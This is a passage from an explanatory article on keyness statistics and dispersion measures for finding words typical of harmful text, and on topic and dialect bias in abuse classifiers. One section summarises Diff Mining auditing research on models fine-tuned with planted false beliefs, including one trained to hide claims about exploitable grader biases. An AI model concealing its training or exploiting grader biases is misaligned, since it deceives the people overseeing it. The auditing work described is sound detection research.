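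A word can still have a high total score just because it is frequent. If "you" averages only 0.05 over 20,000 occurrences, its total is 1,000, while a slur that averages 4 over 50 occurrences has a total of 200. Totals are useful, though, because the totals of all the words add up to the log likelihood ratio of the whole collection. They therefore show which words contribute most to the collection's resemblance to the harm model's output.

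Neural models may also handle rare words better than word counts do, because their estimates can draw on similar words and spellings, not only on the word's own occurrences. A model trained on many insults may give a sensible probability to an insult that was rare in its training text. How much this steadies the averages probably depends on how much text the two models shared in earlier training.

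### The dispute over G²

Most keyword studies rank words by statistical significance. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd (2021), in *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis*, report on a survey of 84 such studies. Of those that clearly named their statistic, 81% used a significance measure, usually G², which all the common software offers.

Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, argued that this practice contradicts the field's own definition of a keyword, a word with an unusually high frequency compared with some norm. They reasoned that the ranking should therefore show how large the difference in frequency is. They compared three British broadsheets from 1993 (96 million words) with the same papers from 2005 (156 million words). "The" ranked second by G², with a score of 32,366, although it was only 9.7% more frequent in 1993. "Serb" and "British" ranked 33rd and 34th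 by G², but "Serb" was about sixteen times as frequent in 1993 as in 2005 and "British" only about one and a half times.

Gabrielatos and Marchi then ranked the same words by percentage difference in frequency, which gives the same order as the log ratio. The top 100 words in this ranking and the top 100 by G² had only three words in common. In a second comparison, between one million words from the *Guardian*'s media section and six million words of its hard news, the two lists had 38 words in common. Since most studies examine only about the top 100 words, the choice of statistic can change nearly all the words the analyst examines.

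Sönning has a further objection, which is that G² exaggerates the evidence. It treats a corpus as a bag of words drawn independently of each other, whereas a writer who uses a word once is likely to use it again. He gives an invented example with ten texts in each corpus, in which a word occurs 130 times in one and 22 times in the other. The test behind G² gives a probability below one in a quadrillion of getting such a difference by chance. A test that compares the texts instead of the individual words gives about 2%. (Whether a word is spread evenly over the texts matters for every measure discussed here, including the log ratio.)

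Defenders of G² reply that the right measure depends on whether one is studying a single text, a collection or a large corpus. They consider a ranking by G² still suitable for finding the features that stand out in a text, especially alongside a separate measure of how strong the evidence is. The weaknesses of effect sizes also support their case. In *Not just frequency*, Gries (2025) compared the academic texts in the Brown corpus, a small collection of American English, with the rest of the corpus. Thousands of words got a perfect score on his measure of association, which ignores frequency, because they occurred only in the academic texts. A random sample of them included "brucellosis", "exogamy" and "glycerolized". Gries says such a list is correct but not useful to someone who wants to know what academic writing is like in general.

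The G² list from the same comparison includes some useful words, such as "data", "analysis" and "results", but it ranks "of" second and "is" third. Gries objects that G² mixes frequency and association in a way that is hard to untangle, and recommends measuring them separately, along with dispersion.

Before their 2021 paper, Pojanapunya and Watson Todd also compared the two kinds of measure on harmful text, using advance-fee scam letters, which promise a fortune in return for an upfront payment. They measured the letters against the British National Corpus, a general collection of 100 million words, once with G² and once with the odds ratio. Both lists reflected what the letters were about, but G² brought out words that are fairly common in general use and help to characterise the genre, while the odds ratio brought out more specialised words. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd conclude that G²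 is better for describing a type of text, and the odds ratio for critical studies that look closely at unusual words.

A search for harmful words seems closer to the second purpose, since a slur or a specific threat is usually rare. But some common words also differ greatly in frequency between harmful and harmless texts. *Detecting advance fee fraud emails using self-referential pronouns* reports that words such as "I" and "my" are seven times as frequent in scam emails as in other emails. That is a log ratio of 2.81, the same as for the misspelling above, but supported by far more evidence. These pronouns would help a spam filter, but they are still surface markers, because replacing "I" with "we" would not change what the scammer is asking for.

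### Combining size and evidence

Evert (2022), in *Measuring Keyness*, finds that dropping words whose difference isn't significant hardly reduces log ratio's preference for rare words. For example, in two corpora of equal size, a word that occurs ten times in one and never in the other has a G² of 13.9, which passes the usual significance threshold of one in a thousand. Its log ratio, with 0.5 added to each count, is 4.39, so it still ranks far above "you".

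Evert also points out that analysts often ignore the number of words they test. If 100,000 words had no real difference in frequency, about a hundred would still pass that threshold by chance.

Evert's solution is a conservative log ratio called *LRC*. It starts with a confidence interval, the range of log ratios reasonably compatible with the counts, and widens this range to allow for the number of words tested. If the range includes zero, the word scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the end of the range closest to zero, so words are ranked by the smallest difference reasonably compatible with the counts.

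In the example above, with 10,000 candidate words and the usual 95% confidence level, this method lowers the slur's score from 5.64 to about 1.45 and the score of "you" from 0.42 to about 0.34. The slur still scores higher, but by much less. A word that never occurs in the reference corpus needs at least 19 occurrences in the target corpus to score above zero, so the misspelling disappears from the list. The drawback is that a slur with ten occurrences would disappear too.

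Another compromise, called *simple maths*, adds the same adjustable constant to both frequencies per million words, then divides one by the other. With a constant of 1, the slur scores 25.5 and "you" scores 1.33. With a constant of 1,000, the slur scores 1.05 and "you" scores 1.31, so "you" ranks higher. According to R Documentation, the method seems to have no convincing mathematical justification. It does make the preference for common or rare words an explicit setting. One could adjust a likelihood contrast the same way by adding a small constant to both models' probabilities before taking the ratio, which works like a softer probability floor.

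Researchers who work with language models often use *z-scored log-odds with a prior*. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* calculates it in two steps. The first is the logarithm of an odds ratio with $\alpha_w$ imaginary occurrences of the word added to each side:

$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{f_1+\alpha_w}{n_1+\alpha_0-f_1-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{f_2+\alpha_w}{n_2+\alpha_0-f_2-\alpha_w}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the total number of imaginary occurrences for all words. These added occurrences, called the *prior*, pull the score towards zero, most strongly when one of the real counts is very small. The paper sets $\alpha_w$ to 1% of the word's combined count in both corpora, which adds 350 occurrences of "you" and about half an occurrence of the slur to each of our corpora. This lowers the slur's log-odds from 3.91 to 3.51, in natural logarithms.

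The second step divides the result by an estimate of its standard error, which is large for rare words:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{f_1+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{f_2+\alpha_w}}}$$

This gives 26.8 for "you" and 4.3 for the slur, so "you" is first again. Dividing by the standard error turns the effect size into a significance measure, and the result for "you" is almost exactly the square root of its G². The division does keep words that occur by chance from ranking high. A word that occurs twice in the target corpus and never in the reference corpus has log-odds of 4.6, higher than the slur's, but a z-score of only 0.65.

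### What such lists contain

The lists in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* show this bias toward common words. On the polite list, "Thanks" (11.9) is followed by "help" (10.3) and "for" (9.3). "For" is hardly a polite word, but it ranks above "please" (8.7), probably because it appears in phrases like "Thanks for your help". A contextual likelihood contrast would give "for" a lower score in such a phrase if both models gave it a high probability after "Thanks".

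The top token on the list for toxic text is "you", with a z-score of 39.7. "Shit" is second, with 35.0, and a quotation mark is third. "Her" and "I" both rank above "fucking", and "idiot" is only 26th, below "me" and "him". On the non-toxic list, "the" is second and "in" is fourth.

"You" is also fifth on the polite list, probably because insults and polite requests both address someone directly more often than the texts they are compared with. The word marks a conversational style that accompanies toxicity in one dataset and politeness in the other, so someone who saw only the toxic list could wrongly highlight every "you" as toxic.

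The lists nevertheless contain real information about the classes. The paper uses them to steer a language model by making high-scoring tokens more probable, though only among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens, the share of texts with the intended level of politeness fell by 25 to 36 percentage points, so it matters which tokens have which scores. But steering can work if the scores are useful as a whole, so its success doesn't show that "for" or "you" makes any difference on its own.

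### How accurate and stable the rankings are

We can't tell which measure gives the best list overall by arguing about individual words. Sönning tested 32 measures on finding the verbs typical of academic writing, a task with a known answer. He took research articles and fiction from a large corpus of American English, about 140 million words of each, and divided them into 100 smaller collections, each with roughly 260 texts of each kind. Every measure ranked the same 700 verbs in each collection.

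Sönning judged the rankings by *coverage* and *reliability*. An established list of academic vocabulary included 223 of the 700 verbs, and coverage is the share of those 223 that appeared in a measure's top 223. Reliability is roughly the average correlation between the 100 rankings that one measure produced. It is close to 1 if the ranking hardly changes from one sample of texts to the next.

| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
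|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon rank sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in the share of texts containing the verb | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Test behind G² | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The Wilcoxon test ranks all the texts by how often they use the verb and checks whether the academic texts tend to rank higher. G² has a coverage of 0.48, but a random ranking would on average place 223 out of 700, or 32%, of the right verbs in the top group. G² is thus closer to chance than to the best measures.

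This is a strong argument against using G² by default, but it doesn't show that effect sizes are better. The difference between two relative frequencies did better than their ratio on both criteria. Sönning suspects this is partly because the difference also favours common verbs. The vocabulary list he judged the measures against reflects both frequency and spread across texts, so it may unfairly favour measures that combine several such qualities.

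A list of useful academic verbs may not be a good guide to harmful words, because a moderator may care very much about a slur that occurs once in a million words, while a student has little use for a verb that rare. Sönning's runner-up among the frequency measures, the difference in frequency, would rank "you" far above the slur in our example, since the difference is 5,000 per million words for "you" and 49 per million for the slur. His experiment also left out the rarest words, as every verb occurred more than ten times per million words of academic text, or about 14 times on average in the academic half of each collection. The log ratio would probably be less stable on a full vocabulary with thousands of words that occur once or twice.

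A highly reliable measure can still be wrong, for example if it always puts "you", "I" and "her" at the top of a list of toxic words.

### Making a word list from likelihood contrasts

The average contrast is the better starting point for a list of possibly harmful words, because a word doesn't rank higher just for being common. But a rare word can have a high average by chance. To guard against this, one can adapt Evert's idea and rank words by the lower end of a confidence interval around the average.

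Suppose a rare word occurs three times, with scores of 6, 5 and 1. Its average is 4, but the scores vary so much that a standard 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to 10.6. Another word occurs 400 times with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives an interval from about 1.3 to 1.7. If words are ranked by the lower end of the interval, the second word ranks higher, although its average is much smaller. The rare word may still be harmful despite its low rank, so it is worth checking separately.

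These intervals are too narrow if many of the occurrences come from the same few texts. They also leave out the uncertainty in the two models, which would give somewhat different scores if they had been trained on different samples. One can measure this uncertainty with a small-scale version of Sönning's design, by splitting each model's training texts in half, training one pair of models on each set of halves, and comparing the two rankings. It is best to compare common and rare words separately, because a high correlation over the whole vocabulary may come mostly from the common words even when the order of the rare ones is close to random.

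The comparison model is worth checking in a similar way. In the studies that Pojanapunya and Watson Todd review, the size of the reference corpus had little effect on the keywords, but its genre often changed them. One study compared a single text with nine genres, and the resulting keyword lists overlapped with one another by between 20% and 70%. In another, a reference corpus very similar to the target brought out specific content such as technical terms, while one from a different genre brought out broader themes and features of style. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd suggest using a large general corpus or combining the lists from several comparisons. With likelihood contrasts, one could run two or three comparison models trained on different kinds of ordinary text and see which words stay near the top. Words that score high with only one of them probably do so because of something peculiar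 to that model.

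## Checking whether a word is spread across texts or comes from a few

A single text can put a word at the top of a list. Keyness statistics pool all of a word's occurrences in a collection, so 100 uses of an insult by one commenter count the same as one use each by 100 commenters. The insult is evidence about harmful comments in general only if many people use it.

Words often cluster in a few texts. The Brown corpus consists of 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. "Enormous" and "staining" both occur 37 times in it, but "enormous" appears in 36 samples and "staining" in only one (Gries, 2020, *Analyzing Dispersion*). Words in harmful text probably cluster at least as much, since abusive users repeat their catchphrases and scammers reuse templates.

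Clustering can distort likelihood contrasts whether it occurs in the harm model's training texts or in the texts we score. If one spam template appears thousands of times in the training data, the harm model will assign its phrases very high probability. Those phrases will then score high wherever they occur, even if hundreds of unrelated people use them in the texts we score. So it is worth checking how words are spread in both collections.

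### Three measures of dispersion

*Dispersion* is how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over the texts of a collection. The simplest measure is *range*, the number or share of texts that contain the word. Range is easy to understand, but a text counts the same whether it contains the word once or fifty times, and whether it is long or short. Range also depends heavily on a word's frequency. Wulff and Gries report in *CLLT ‘vs’ Corpora and IJCL* that frequency accounts for 91% to 96% of the variation in range across six widely used corpora.

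Gries (2008), in *Dispersions and adjusted frequencies in corpora*, proposed a finer measure called *deviation of proportions*, or *DP*. It compares each text's share of the word's occurrences with that text's share of the whole collection:

$$DP = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{v_i}{f} - s_i\right|$$

Here $v_i$ is the number of occurrences in text $i$, $f$ is the total number of occurrences, and $s_i$ is the length of text $i$ as a share of all the words in the collection. DP is the share of occurrences we would have to move to other texts to make the spread even. It is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 if all the occurrences are in one short text.

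Gries later suggested using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{f}\,\log_2\frac{v_i/f}{s_i}$$

Texts without the word add nothing to the sum. The formula is the same as the one for the divergence between two models' predictions, except that it sums over texts instead of the vocabulary and uses base-2 logarithms. Wulff and Gries prefer this measure because it had the weakest correlation with frequency of the dispersion measures Gries compared.

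Suppose the target and reference corpora each contain 100 texts of 1,000 words. The table shows four words that each occur 100 times in the target corpus and never in the reference corpus.

| Where the 100 occurrences are | Range | DP | $D_{KL}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in every text | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Two in each of 50 texts | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One in each of 49 texts, 51 in another | 50% | 0.50 | 2.89 |
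| All in one text | 1% | 0.99 | 6.64 |

All four words have a G² of 138.6 and a log ratio of 7.65 (with 0.5 added to each count), because these statistics use only the total counts. Range and DP distinguish the most evenly spread word from the most concentrated one, but they are the same for the two words in between, even though half of one word's occurrences come from a single text. Only the Kullback–Leibler divergence differs between those two words.

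Rare words look badly spread on all three measures. A slur that occurs five times, in five different texts, has a range of 5% and a DP of 0.95, although five occurrences can't be spread any more widely than that. For rare words, comparing the number of texts with the number of occurrences is more informative. Five occurrences in five texts are much better evidence of general use than five in one text.

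### Keeping frequency, association and dispersion apart

Corpus linguists have tried several ways of including dispersion in keyness. Some drop words that appear in too few texts, and others calculate G² from the number of texts containing a word instead of its number of occurrences. In his 2025 paper, Gries broadens his objection to G² to cover any method that produces only one number. A word can be typical of a collection because it is frequent there, because it is rare elsewhere, or because it appears throughout the texts, and a single score doesn't show which.

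He therefore measures each property separately. Frequency is the logarithm of the word's count in the target corpus. Association is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each corpus's share of the word's occurrences with its share of the total text. Dispersion is the word's evenness in the target corpus minus its evenness in the reference corpus. He rescales all three to make them comparable.

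Dividing the two-term version of G² by twice the word's total count gives the same divergence as the association measure, but in natural instead of base-2 logarithms. In the earlier example, the divergence is 0.015 for "you" and 0.86 for the slur, so removing the effect of frequency puts the slur far ahead.

In his comparison of academic texts with the rest of the Brown corpus, association and dispersion were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.23), so each provides information that the other lacks. The words with the highest dispersion scores included "results", "such", "relatively", "method" and "however", which are useful in most academic fields. The top 50 words by G² included "staining" and "bronchial", although each occurs in only one file.

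Gries judged these lists by reading them, so they illustrate his argument more than they test it. In abusive comments, "you" may be the evenly spread word that corresponds to "however". A threat that appears in only one text is still a threat, though it is weak evidence about other texts. Dispersion shows how far a finding generalises, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular passage is harmful.

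Gries also offers ways to combine the three numbers into one score, such as multiplying association by frequency and adding dispersion. An analyst can give more weight to whichever property matters most. However, he considers the separate values more informative. This seems right for harmful text, where a combined score could rank a rare slur too low or a common pronoun too high without showing why.

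### Dispersion and genre in French novels

In *Evaluation of Measures of Distinctiveness*, Du, Dudar and Schöch (2022) tested whether measures that account for a word's dispersion across texts find more useful words. They used 160 French novels from the 1980s and 160 from the 1990s. A quarter were highbrow novels, and the rest were sentimental novels, crime fiction or science fiction. For each of these four types, they ranked the words that distinguished it from the other three and the words that distinguished the other three from it. They then trained a simple classifier to use the top words from these eight lists to identify which type of novel a 5,000-word passage came from.

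The table shows the median F1 scores for the 1980s novels when the classifier used the top ten words from each list. Guessing among four equally common groups would score about 0.25.

| Measure | What it compares | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of relative frequencies | Total counts | 0.22 |
| G² | Total counts | 0.45 |
| Wilcoxon rank sum test | Frequencies in each passage | 0.63 |
| Welch's t-test | Frequencies in each passage | 0.65 |
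| Eta | DP | 0.76 |
| Zeta | Share of passages containing the word | 0.77 |

*Zeta* is the share of target passages containing a word minus the share of comparison passages containing it. When the passages are whole texts, Zeta is the same as the difference in range, which did nearly best in Sönning's test on academic verbs. The ratio of relative frequencies ranks words in the same order as the log ratio. It did badly, probably because its top words were too rare to appear in most of the passages.

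Du and colleagues also classified novels in seven languages by period, 1840–1860 or 1900–1920. Measures that take account of spread usually did better here too, and the ratio did worst in every language. The advantage of the spread-based measures shrank as the classifier was given longer word lists. In the French test, the choice of measure made no significant difference once the lists had 3,000 words or more.

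The classification task favours evenly spread words, because a word can help classify a short passage only if it appears there. Du and colleagues expect this advantage to be smaller with longer passages. Passages from the same novel may also appear in both the training and test data, since Schöch (2024), in *Comparing Comparisons*, describes dividing the data by passage. This overlap would make classification easier than it is for a new novel.

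Du and colleagues point out that a word can help a classifier without seeming distinctive to a reader. Schöch describes a separate test of this, in which annotators compared keywords with scholarly descriptions of each genre. For the settings typical of science fiction, 9 of Zeta's top 50 words, including "planet" and "universe", matched the descriptions, compared with 7 for Welch's t-test and 3 for G². But the annotators often disagreed (agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the matches for other parts of the descriptions varied a lot.

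A later experiment shows that measures of spread can also fail. In *Exploring Measures of Distinctiveness*, Dudar and Schöch made 320 artificial novels by drawing words at random from real novels, which removed all differences of genre. They divided the artificial novels into two halves and planted an invented word 1,000 times in each half. They put all 1,000 occurrences in a single passage in one half and varied the spread in the other.

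As expected, G² and the ratio did not change with the word's spread. Zeta and the Wilcoxon test almost always ranked the invented word first once it appeared ten times in each of 100 passages. Eta, which had done well on real novels, ranked it first only when it appeared once in each of 1,000 passages. On this evidence, Zeta is the safer choice for ranking words by spread, and DP is more useful for describing words that another measure has already picked out.

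Zeta has a weakness on harmful text, though, because it can rank a common word above a slur that appears only in harmful comments. A slur found in 2% of harmful comments and in no others has a Zeta of only 0.02, while "you" has a Zeta of 0.15 if it is found in 45% of harmful comments and 30% of others.

### Counting contexts in Diff Mining

In Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues apply a similar idea to a fine-tuned model and its base. By default, they run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they find the 100 tokens in the whole vocabulary whose logits training has raised the most. Each token's score is the number of contexts in which it makes this top 100:

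$$c(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{30{,}000} \mathbf{1}\big[v \in \text{top 100 in context } j\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if token $v$ is in the top 100 in that context and 0 otherwise. As with range, a very large boost in one context counts no more than a moderate one, so a few extreme values can't put a token at the top. Kocher and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as ranking tokens by their mean or median logit difference, gave noisy results or none.

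They also tried counting the contexts in which a token's logit rises at all. In a model trained on false claims about cake baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, and the logit of "Applied" rose in 20,179. Unlike the top-100 rule, this count depends on the arbitrary constant that can be added to all the logits in a context without changing the model's probabilities.

The count differs from range in two ways. It includes tokens that never appear in the web texts, because it uses the models' predictions rather than the texts' own words. It also treats the 30 positions in each text as separate contexts, so one text can add up to 30 to a token's score. Finding out how many texts contributed to a score would require a separate count.

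Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with *Activation Difference Lens*, which averages the differences between the two models' internal activations and translates the result into tokens. They used small Qwen models trained on synthetic documents containing the false baking claims. Some were trained only on these documents, and others on a mixture with up to twice as much ordinary text, which makes the baking material harder to detect. The researchers used a language model to judge how many of the listed tokens were relevant to the training. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens for every mixture. An AI agent that could query both models also described the training more accurately with Diff Mining's list than with the other list.

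This is good evidence that counting contexts works for finding the subject of a fine-tune. But the comparison covers only one family of models and one subject. The judge was asked about relevance to that subject, so the comparison doesn't test whether the method can separate harmful words from other words on the same topic.

The test with the 52 false claims about automatic graders was more realistic, because the model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had further training to hide them. In the list that pointed to at least a third of these claims, "AI" was among the most boosted tokens in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. (One claim was that graders penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.)

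Further down the list, tokens that match a planted claim are harder to tell apart from common words. "Perl", which matches a claim about another programming language, has 7.4%, but "for" has 7.7% and "to" has 7.5%. The claims also cover so many subjects, from chemistry to poetry, that a few tokens might match one by chance. A list from a model without the planted claims would show how often this happens.

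A token with a low count can still be important. When Kocher and colleagues used school mathematics problems instead of web text, "odds" rose to fourth place, with 14.5%. The word matches a claim about how graders want probabilities written. Some harmful words may also be boosted only in a particular kind of conversation. In a large mixed collection, they would seem to come from a few unusual texts, so it helps to measure dispersion within each topic or language as well as overall.

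### Evenly spread surface markers

A dispersion check removes words that come from only a few texts, but it won't remove a surface marker that appears in nearly every text. Kocher and colleagues' cluster of all-capitals fragments is an example, since headings such as "WORKSHOP OVERVIEW" and "TECHNICAL METHODOLOGY" are common in the synthetic documents. Counting the training documents that contain such headings would make the marker look more trustworthy.

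The counting rule itself ranks such markers highly. For one cake-baking model, the most frequently boosted token was "Technique", boosted in 20.1% of contexts, followed by "professionalism" at 17.4%. Both reflect the promotional tone of the documents. "Frozen", which is closer to a false claim (that bakers should use butter straight from the freezer), was boosted in 9.6%. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without revealing the secret word "smile". Its list included "selfies" at 51.8%, but "—you" and "—it", which begin with a dash, were slightly higher.

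Mixing ordinary web text into the training data in many cases boosted pornographic and vulgar tokens, even though the planted claims had nothing to do with sex. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that more web text brought them back. Anyone who saw only the list of boosted tokens might conclude that the model had trained on a pornographic dataset.

### Averaging, resampling and reporting by text

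If one user wrote 300 of the comments, or 300 messages share a template, those texts aren't independent evidence. It is better to count each author or template as one unit. The same grouping applies when checking the models by training new pairs on separate halves of the data. All of an author's texts should go into the same half, or both pairs will learn that author's habits.

Next, average a word's scores within each text, and then average the results over the texts that contain it:

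$$\bar{s}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\bar{s}_{w,d}$$

Here $m$ is the number of texts containing word $w$, and $\bar{s}_{w,d}$ is the word's average likelihood contrast in text $d$. Suppose a word occurs 180 times in one text, always with a score of 4, and once in each of 19 other texts, always with a score of 0.2. The average over all 199 occurrences is 3.64. The average over the 20 texts is 0.39, which describes the word's score in a typical text much better.

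Repetition can also lower scores. After a word has appeared several times in a text, both models usually assign it a high probability, so its later occurrences may score close to zero even if the first one scored high. Averaging within texts doesn't correct this, so a separate average for first occurrences is useful.

Resampling whole texts shows how far the result depends on particular texts. In the example, we would draw 20 texts at random from the 20 that contain the word, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0.20 to 0.77, depending mostly on how often the unusual text was drawn. Resampling the 199 occurrences instead would give a range of about 3.5 to 3.8, which looks precise but excludes the typical score of 0.2.

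A similar method can test whether a word is really more typical of one collection than another. In *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, Mildenberger (2023) shares Sönning's objection that the usual test for G² treats words as independent draws. When he applied that test to two decades of Irish parliamentary debates, about 40% of the 193,170 distinct words differed significantly in frequency. Some of these differences are surely real, but a single debate on an unusual subject can make its vocabulary look significant.

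Mildenberger instead pools the texts of both corpora, shuffles them, and splits them into two groups with the original numbers of texts. He recalculates the keyness score after each shuffle and checks how often it is at least as high as the real one. In the example with 100 texts in each corpus, the word that occurs 100 times in a single text has a G² of 138.6 after every shuffle, because all of its occurrences always end up in one group. The real score is therefore no evidence of a general difference. The word that occurs once in every target text would get a score that high only if all 100 of those texts landed in the same group again, which practically never happens.

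The same test works for the difference between a word's average likelihood contrast in harmful and harmless texts. However, Mildenberger's method assumes that the texts in the two collections are similar in kind and length. Otherwise, a significant result may reflect only a difference in genre.

Resampling can't measure the uncertainty for a word that occurs in only one text, because every resample gives the same average. The interval then has zero width, which looks like perfect precision. Words found in fewer than about five texts are better listed separately and read in context.

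Finally, each high-scoring word should appear with the number and share of texts that contain it. An entry might read: "clown", average contrast 1.8, interval 1.2 to 2.4, 60 occurrences in 45 of 2,000 texts (2.3%), at most 4 from one author. If those 60 occurrences came from only 2 texts, the reader would know to check those texts before drawing conclusions about the word.

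## Separating harm from topic, style and dialect

A word can appear in many harmful texts without making them harmful. If the harm model's training texts contain more football talk or slang than the comparison model's, football words or slang will score high even if they have nothing to do with the harm.

### Topic words in abuse datasets

A random sample of tweets contains very little abuse, so people who build abuse datasets look where they expect to find it, and this affects which words seem abusive. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined the size of this effect in six datasets. One of them, the Waseem dataset, contains about 16,000 tweets collected by searching for words likely to accompany abuse. Many of the tweets are about whether women should commentate on football, and these are often sexist.

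Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in this dataset by *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log\frac{p(w \mid \text{abusive})}{p(w)}$$

This is a log ratio of word frequencies, with the abusive posts as the target corpus and the whole dataset as the reference corpus. The top ten words were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". In a dataset closer to a random sample of tweets, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words. (Even there, two of the ten were forms of a slur that many Black Americans also use as a friendly term.)

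Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. A harm model trained on the same abusive tweets would probably also give "football" a high score in a match report.

The topic words had also made the classifier look better than it was. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 of these words from the dataset, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.75. On the other five datasets, a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Part of the problem was that two people had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one person had written 99% of the racist ones, so the classifier could also learn their personal habits.

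In another dataset, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words, because of the antisemitic belief that Jews control the American media. "Hollywood" is part of the harm in a post that makes this accusation, but only a surface marker in a film review. So a reader can't tell from a word list alone whether a word is a surface marker.

The six datasets come from different websites, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between them is due to the search for abuse. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore drew both random and topic-based samples from each of two sources, comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and comments from the platform Civil Comments. The table shows how well a classifier found the abusive posts (F1).

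| Source | Random sample | Topic-based sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The source of the texts made a bigger difference than how they were sampled. Razo and Kübler measured accuracy rather than which words were predictive, so their result doesn't cast doubt on the football example. But it suggests that a harm model and a comparison model should be trained on texts from the same website, not just texts on the same topics.

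### Identity terms and African American English

Words for groups of people are a special kind of topic word because abusive people often name the group they attack. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found "gay" in 3% of toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages but in only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so "gay" was roughly 13 times as common in toxic comments as in the others, a log ratio of about 2.6. Their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The effect varies a lot between terms. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments (0.7% against 0.6% overall), and "atheist" was slightly less common.

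Dialect can have the same effect. In African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%. They also trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It classified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety more typical of white Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a bias in the same direction with all five Twitter datasets they tried.

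Some of this bias comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When the researchers told people which dialect the tweet was in, this fell to 33.1%. So some of the texts labeled toxic in a harm model's training data are probably harmless texts that annotators misread.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, provide more direct evidence, because they ran two language models on the same tweets. One was plain GPT-2, and the other was GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic comments. They report perplexities, and the logarithm of a perplexity is the average negative log probability per token. The average likelihood contrast is therefore

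$$\bar{s} = \ln(\text{perplexity under } C) - \ln(\text{perplexity under } H)$$

with plain GPT-2 as the harm model, since it is the more inclined of the two to write toxic text.

| Tweets | Perplexity under plain GPT-2 | Perplexity after non-toxic training | Average contrast per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 1.15 |
| Harmless, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 0.92 |
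| Harmless, African American English | 193 | 540 | 1.03 |
| Harmless, mentioning a minority | 129 | 425 | 1.19 |

The harmless tweets that mention a minority score higher than the toxic tweets, and the same is true for both of the other detoxification methods for which Xu and colleagues report perplexities. The two middle rows compare harmless tweets in white-aligned English with their equivalents in African American English. The gap of 0.11 per token between them adds up to about 2.1 over a 20-token tweet, so the dialect alone makes the tweet's likelihood ratio about eight times as large.

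These are averages over whole tweets, so they don't show which words were responsible. Perspective also determined which tweets counted as toxic, so some labels are probably wrong. Still, using this pair of models to find toxic tweets would work less well on tweets about minorities than on others.

Newer systems still have this problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular toxicity model scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services rely too heavily on identity terms and tend to flag harmless sentences about Black, Muslim, Jewish and gay people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that training data filters and guardrails (programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) flagged mentions of transgender people, women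 and Central Americans too often. People would have kept about nine tenths of the flagged content.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, including three recent guardrail models. They checked whether each system ranked hateful statements without slurs or swearing above harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies quoting an insult in order to object to it. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. The larger models did much better than a word list, though. In English, the best one had an AUROC of 0.87 and the word list was no better than guessing, while individual annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. (The guardrail models judge requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, so this was not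 their intended task. The authors are affiliated with a company that builds moderation systems.)

The word list flagged some of the hateful statements, mostly because they contained identity terms such as "gay" and "black", and these same terms caused its false alarms.

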